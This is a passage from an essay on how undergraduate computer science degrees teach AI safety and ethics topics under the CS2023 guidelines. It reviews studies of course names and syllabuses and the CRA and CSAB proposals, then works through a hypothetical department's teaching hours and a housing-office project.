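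Their detailed figures are also limited to AI majors and minors, whereas CS2023 is for computer science degrees. They note that an institution without an AI programme may still teach AI courses, but leave those courses to future research. The survey therefore can't show how many ordinary computer science students now have to study any AI, which is the most basic measure of uptake.

### Do course titles match CS2023?

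Xia, Li and Li (2024), in *Comparative Analysis Vision of Worldwide AI Courses*, compared AI teaching with CS2023 directly. They collected 750 course names from 29 universities in nine countries and concluded that the core courses align with the guidelines. Part of their method was to turn each name into numbers, giving every word $t$ in a name $d$ the weight

$$\mathrm{TF}(t,d)\times\log\frac{N}{\mathrm{DF}(t)}$$

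where $\mathrm{TF}(t,d)$ is how often the word occurs in that name, $N$ is the number of names, and $\mathrm{DF}(t)$ is the number of names that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for more. If "learning" occurs in 75 of the 750 names and "safety" in 3, their weights (with natural logarithms) are about 2.3 and 5.5. A program then sorted the names into eight groups with similar weights. The researchers describe groups for fundamental AI concepts, machine learning, mathematics, and ethics and society, among others.

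This is a reasonable way to see what universities call their courses, but it shows very little about what they teach. Two courses called "Introduction to AI" get identical numbers even if one spends a month on safety and the other omits it. Muzny and colleagues similarly criticize the analysis for not going beyond word counts and the similarity of names.

The conclusion is also hard to test because Xia and colleagues don't specify what would have counted as a mismatch. They treat names such as "fundamentals" and "machine learning" as a match with the CS2023 core. CS2023 makes computer vision and natural language processing optional, but when these appear among the core courses, Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that universities recognise the topics' importance.

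Even a perfect match could not have shown that CS2023 influenced the universities. Xia and colleagues released their study in July 2024, six months after the final report, and few universities could have redesigned a degree in that time. Any overlap more likely arose because the subcommittee and the universities were describing the same field.

### Studies of ethics syllabuses

*A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) examines 24 syllabuses from courses on fairness and ethics in AI and related subjects. The researchers, from Brown University and four other universities, wrote a scoring guide and had a language model apply it as an instructor, a head of department, an institutional reviewer and an external evaluator. They report that the four roles brought out different priorities, which could help a lecturer find gaps in a course.

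However, one model playing four parts can make the same mistake in every role, so its judgments are not independent. The sample consists only of courses on fairness and ethics, so it can't show how many degrees include such a course. The researchers also designed their scoring guide around justice rather than the topics in CS2023.

No published study appears to have counted how many computer science degrees cover the safety or robustness topics in CS2023, although a small one would be easy to miss. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by choosing 100 degrees at random, reading the syllabuses of all the required courses, and recording whether each degree's syllabuses mention topics such as human oversight and distribution shift. If 40 of the 100 covered a topic, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 50%, which is precise enough to tell a common topic from a rare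 one.

Two people would need to classify each syllabus independently, because a phrase like "trustworthy AI" could refer to half a dozen topics. They would also need syllabuses from before 2024 to see whether anything had changed. Even then, a syllabus shows what a lecturer planned to teach, which may differ from what students heard.

### Later proposals

ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI have not replaced CS2023, but other organisations have begun to publish advice on AI degrees. The Computing Research Association (CRA) represents North American computing departments and research laboratories. Its LEVEL UP AI project, funded by the US National Science Foundation, aims to help universities teach AI to more undergraduates.

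The project has produced advice in stages. In September 2025, the Computing Research Association (2025) reported on 32 roundtable discussions with over 200 experts. In November, Tadimalla, Jones and colleagues (2025) published *CRA Summit Report on AI Undergraduate and Graduate Education and Research*, which also covers graduate education and research. They note that its recommendations are not necessarily the foundation's views. The Computing Research Association's *Designing AI Curriculum Pathways* (2026) came out of workshops in Atlanta and Phoenix with 29 participants from 29 institutions. Its status is "Workshop Recommendations". It has a much narrower base than CS2023 and does not change the status of any topic there.

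A proposal with more force comes from CSAB, an organisation founded by ACM and IEEE-CS. It helps set the computing criteria for ABET, the American body that accredits degrees in computing and engineering. CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026) includes draft criteria for bachelor's degrees with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or similar terms in their titles. The Computing Area Delegation is due to vote on the draft criteria on 6 November 2026 and, if it approves them, they will take effect in autumn 2027.

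Accreditation is a stronger incentive than a model curriculum because a department that fails to meet the criteria can lose its accreditation. But the new criteria would not apply to an ordinary computer science degree, even one with a large AI specialism.

CSAB proposes one outcome for AI students in addition to the five that apply to all computing degrees. Graduates should be able to use what they know about AI to "design, implement, and evaluate" solutions to complex problems. In recent editions of ABET's criteria, one of the five general outcomes concerns professional responsibilities and judgements based on legal and ethical principles. The table compares these six outcomes with CS2023:

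| Subject | CS2023 | Outcomes for an AI degree under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating an AI system | CS Core | Named in the new AI outcome |
| Ethics and law | CS Core | General outcome for all computing degrees |
| Human oversight of AI | CS Core | Not named |
| Explainability | CS Core as a societal issue, with specific methods Non-core | Not named |
| AI as a help to attackers | CS Core in Security | Not named |
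| Adversarial examples and distribution shift | Not named | Not named |
| Alignment | Not named | Not named |

The comparison is a little unfair to the proposal, because outcomes are meant to be general. The proposal also has curriculum requirements, which can oblige departments to teach subjects not listed in the outcomes.

The word "evaluate" could cover a lot of safety teaching or very little. A student who built the hospital delivery robot and measured its deliveries per hour would have designed, implemented and evaluated an AI-based solution. A demanding assessor might ask whether deliveries were the right thing to measure, but the learning outcome doesn't require this. The CS Core topic on ill-posed problems in CS2023 comes closer to covering that question.

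### A department that follows the guidelines

A department might offer a computer science degree with 12 computing courses of 40 hours each, or 480 hours. The CS Core takes up 270 of these, and the department chooses how to use the other 210. It teaches uninformed search in an algorithms course and basic probability in a statistics course. The remaining 12 CS Core hours of AI go into a required course that also includes Security's own six hours, and databases fill the rest.

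Students who specialise in AI take a further 40-hour course. The KA Core fills 18 of those hours, which leaves the lecturer 22 for optional material.

In the final year, all students work on the same project for the university's housing office. They build a system that uses a language model to answer questions about rooms and recommends which applicants should get a place first. Their courses have prepared them for some of the questions they should ask about it:

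| Question about the system | Topic | Who has certainly met it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it put any group at a disadvantage? | Bias and fairness | All graduates |
| Could it invent a rule about deposits? | Shortcomings of generative models | All graduates |
| When can staff overrule it? | Human oversight | All graduates |
| Could a fraudster use AI against the office? | AI as a help to attackers | All graduates |
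| How does the language model produce an answer? | How generative models work | AI specialists |
| What share of urgent cases does it miss? | Recall | AI specialists |
| How much worse is a wrong refusal than a wrong offer? | Utility and decision making | AI specialists |
| Is an applicant's video statement a fake? | Deepfakes | Security specialists |
| Which facts moved an applicant down the list? | LIME and Shapley values | Depends on the lecturer (Non-core) |
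| Will it work for next year's applicants? | Distribution shift | Depends on the lecturer (not listed) |
| Can an applicant hide instructions in a letter? | Prompt injection | Depends on the lecturer (not listed) |
| Does the priority score measure what the office wants? | Alignment | Depends on the lecturer (not listed) |

The AI specialists are not ahead on everything. Deepfakes are in the KA Core of Security, so a student can take every AI course the guidelines recommend without studying them. All graduates have some preparation for the last question, because they have met underspecified problems in the CS Core. They might well ask the office what "priority" means, but they are less likely to expect that a system could follow the office's first answer exactly and still give bad recommendations.

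Deciding who deserves a room first also requires ethical reasoning. ACM's *SEP CS Core* lists three required topics under Methods for Ethical Analysis: avoiding fallacies and misrepresentation in arguments, ethical theories and decision-making, and the role of culture in how people design and use technology. Students who have studied these topics should be able to argue for prioritizing low-income applicants over those who live far away, or the reverse, and recognize the assumptions behind each choice. The department would be wise to teach these topics before the project starts.

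Lecturers decide how deeply to cover even the topics that all graduates have met. A lecturer who spends the three AI-SEP hours on a single case and one who goes through the societal issues on a single slide are both following the guidelines, but only the first gives students practice for something like the housing project.

Homework can make up for some of the shortage of time, because core hours don't include it. One online set of teaching materials for the three AI-SEP hours has slides on fairness, bias, the environment and language models, and two worksheets that should take students six to nine hours. *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing* (2025) has examples of how to teach and assess the ethics topics outside the AI area across a range of undergraduate courses.

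The lecturer of the specialist course could spend two of the 22 optional hours on alignment and still have 20 for other subjects. But a colleague who took over the course could use all 22 for computer vision, and the next group of specialists would graduate without hearing about alignment.

Topics that fit into several courses have a different problem, since each lecturer can assume that another will teach them. Prompt injection, for instance, could come up in AI, security or databases. If each of the three lecturers independently has a one in three chance of including it, the probability that a student never meets it is

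$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3=\tfrac{8}{27}\approx 30\%$$

Another 26% of students would have the lesson on prompt injection two or three times, and the average would be one lesson per student. The department could give every student exactly one lesson, with no more teaching time on average, if the three lecturers agreed who would cover it.
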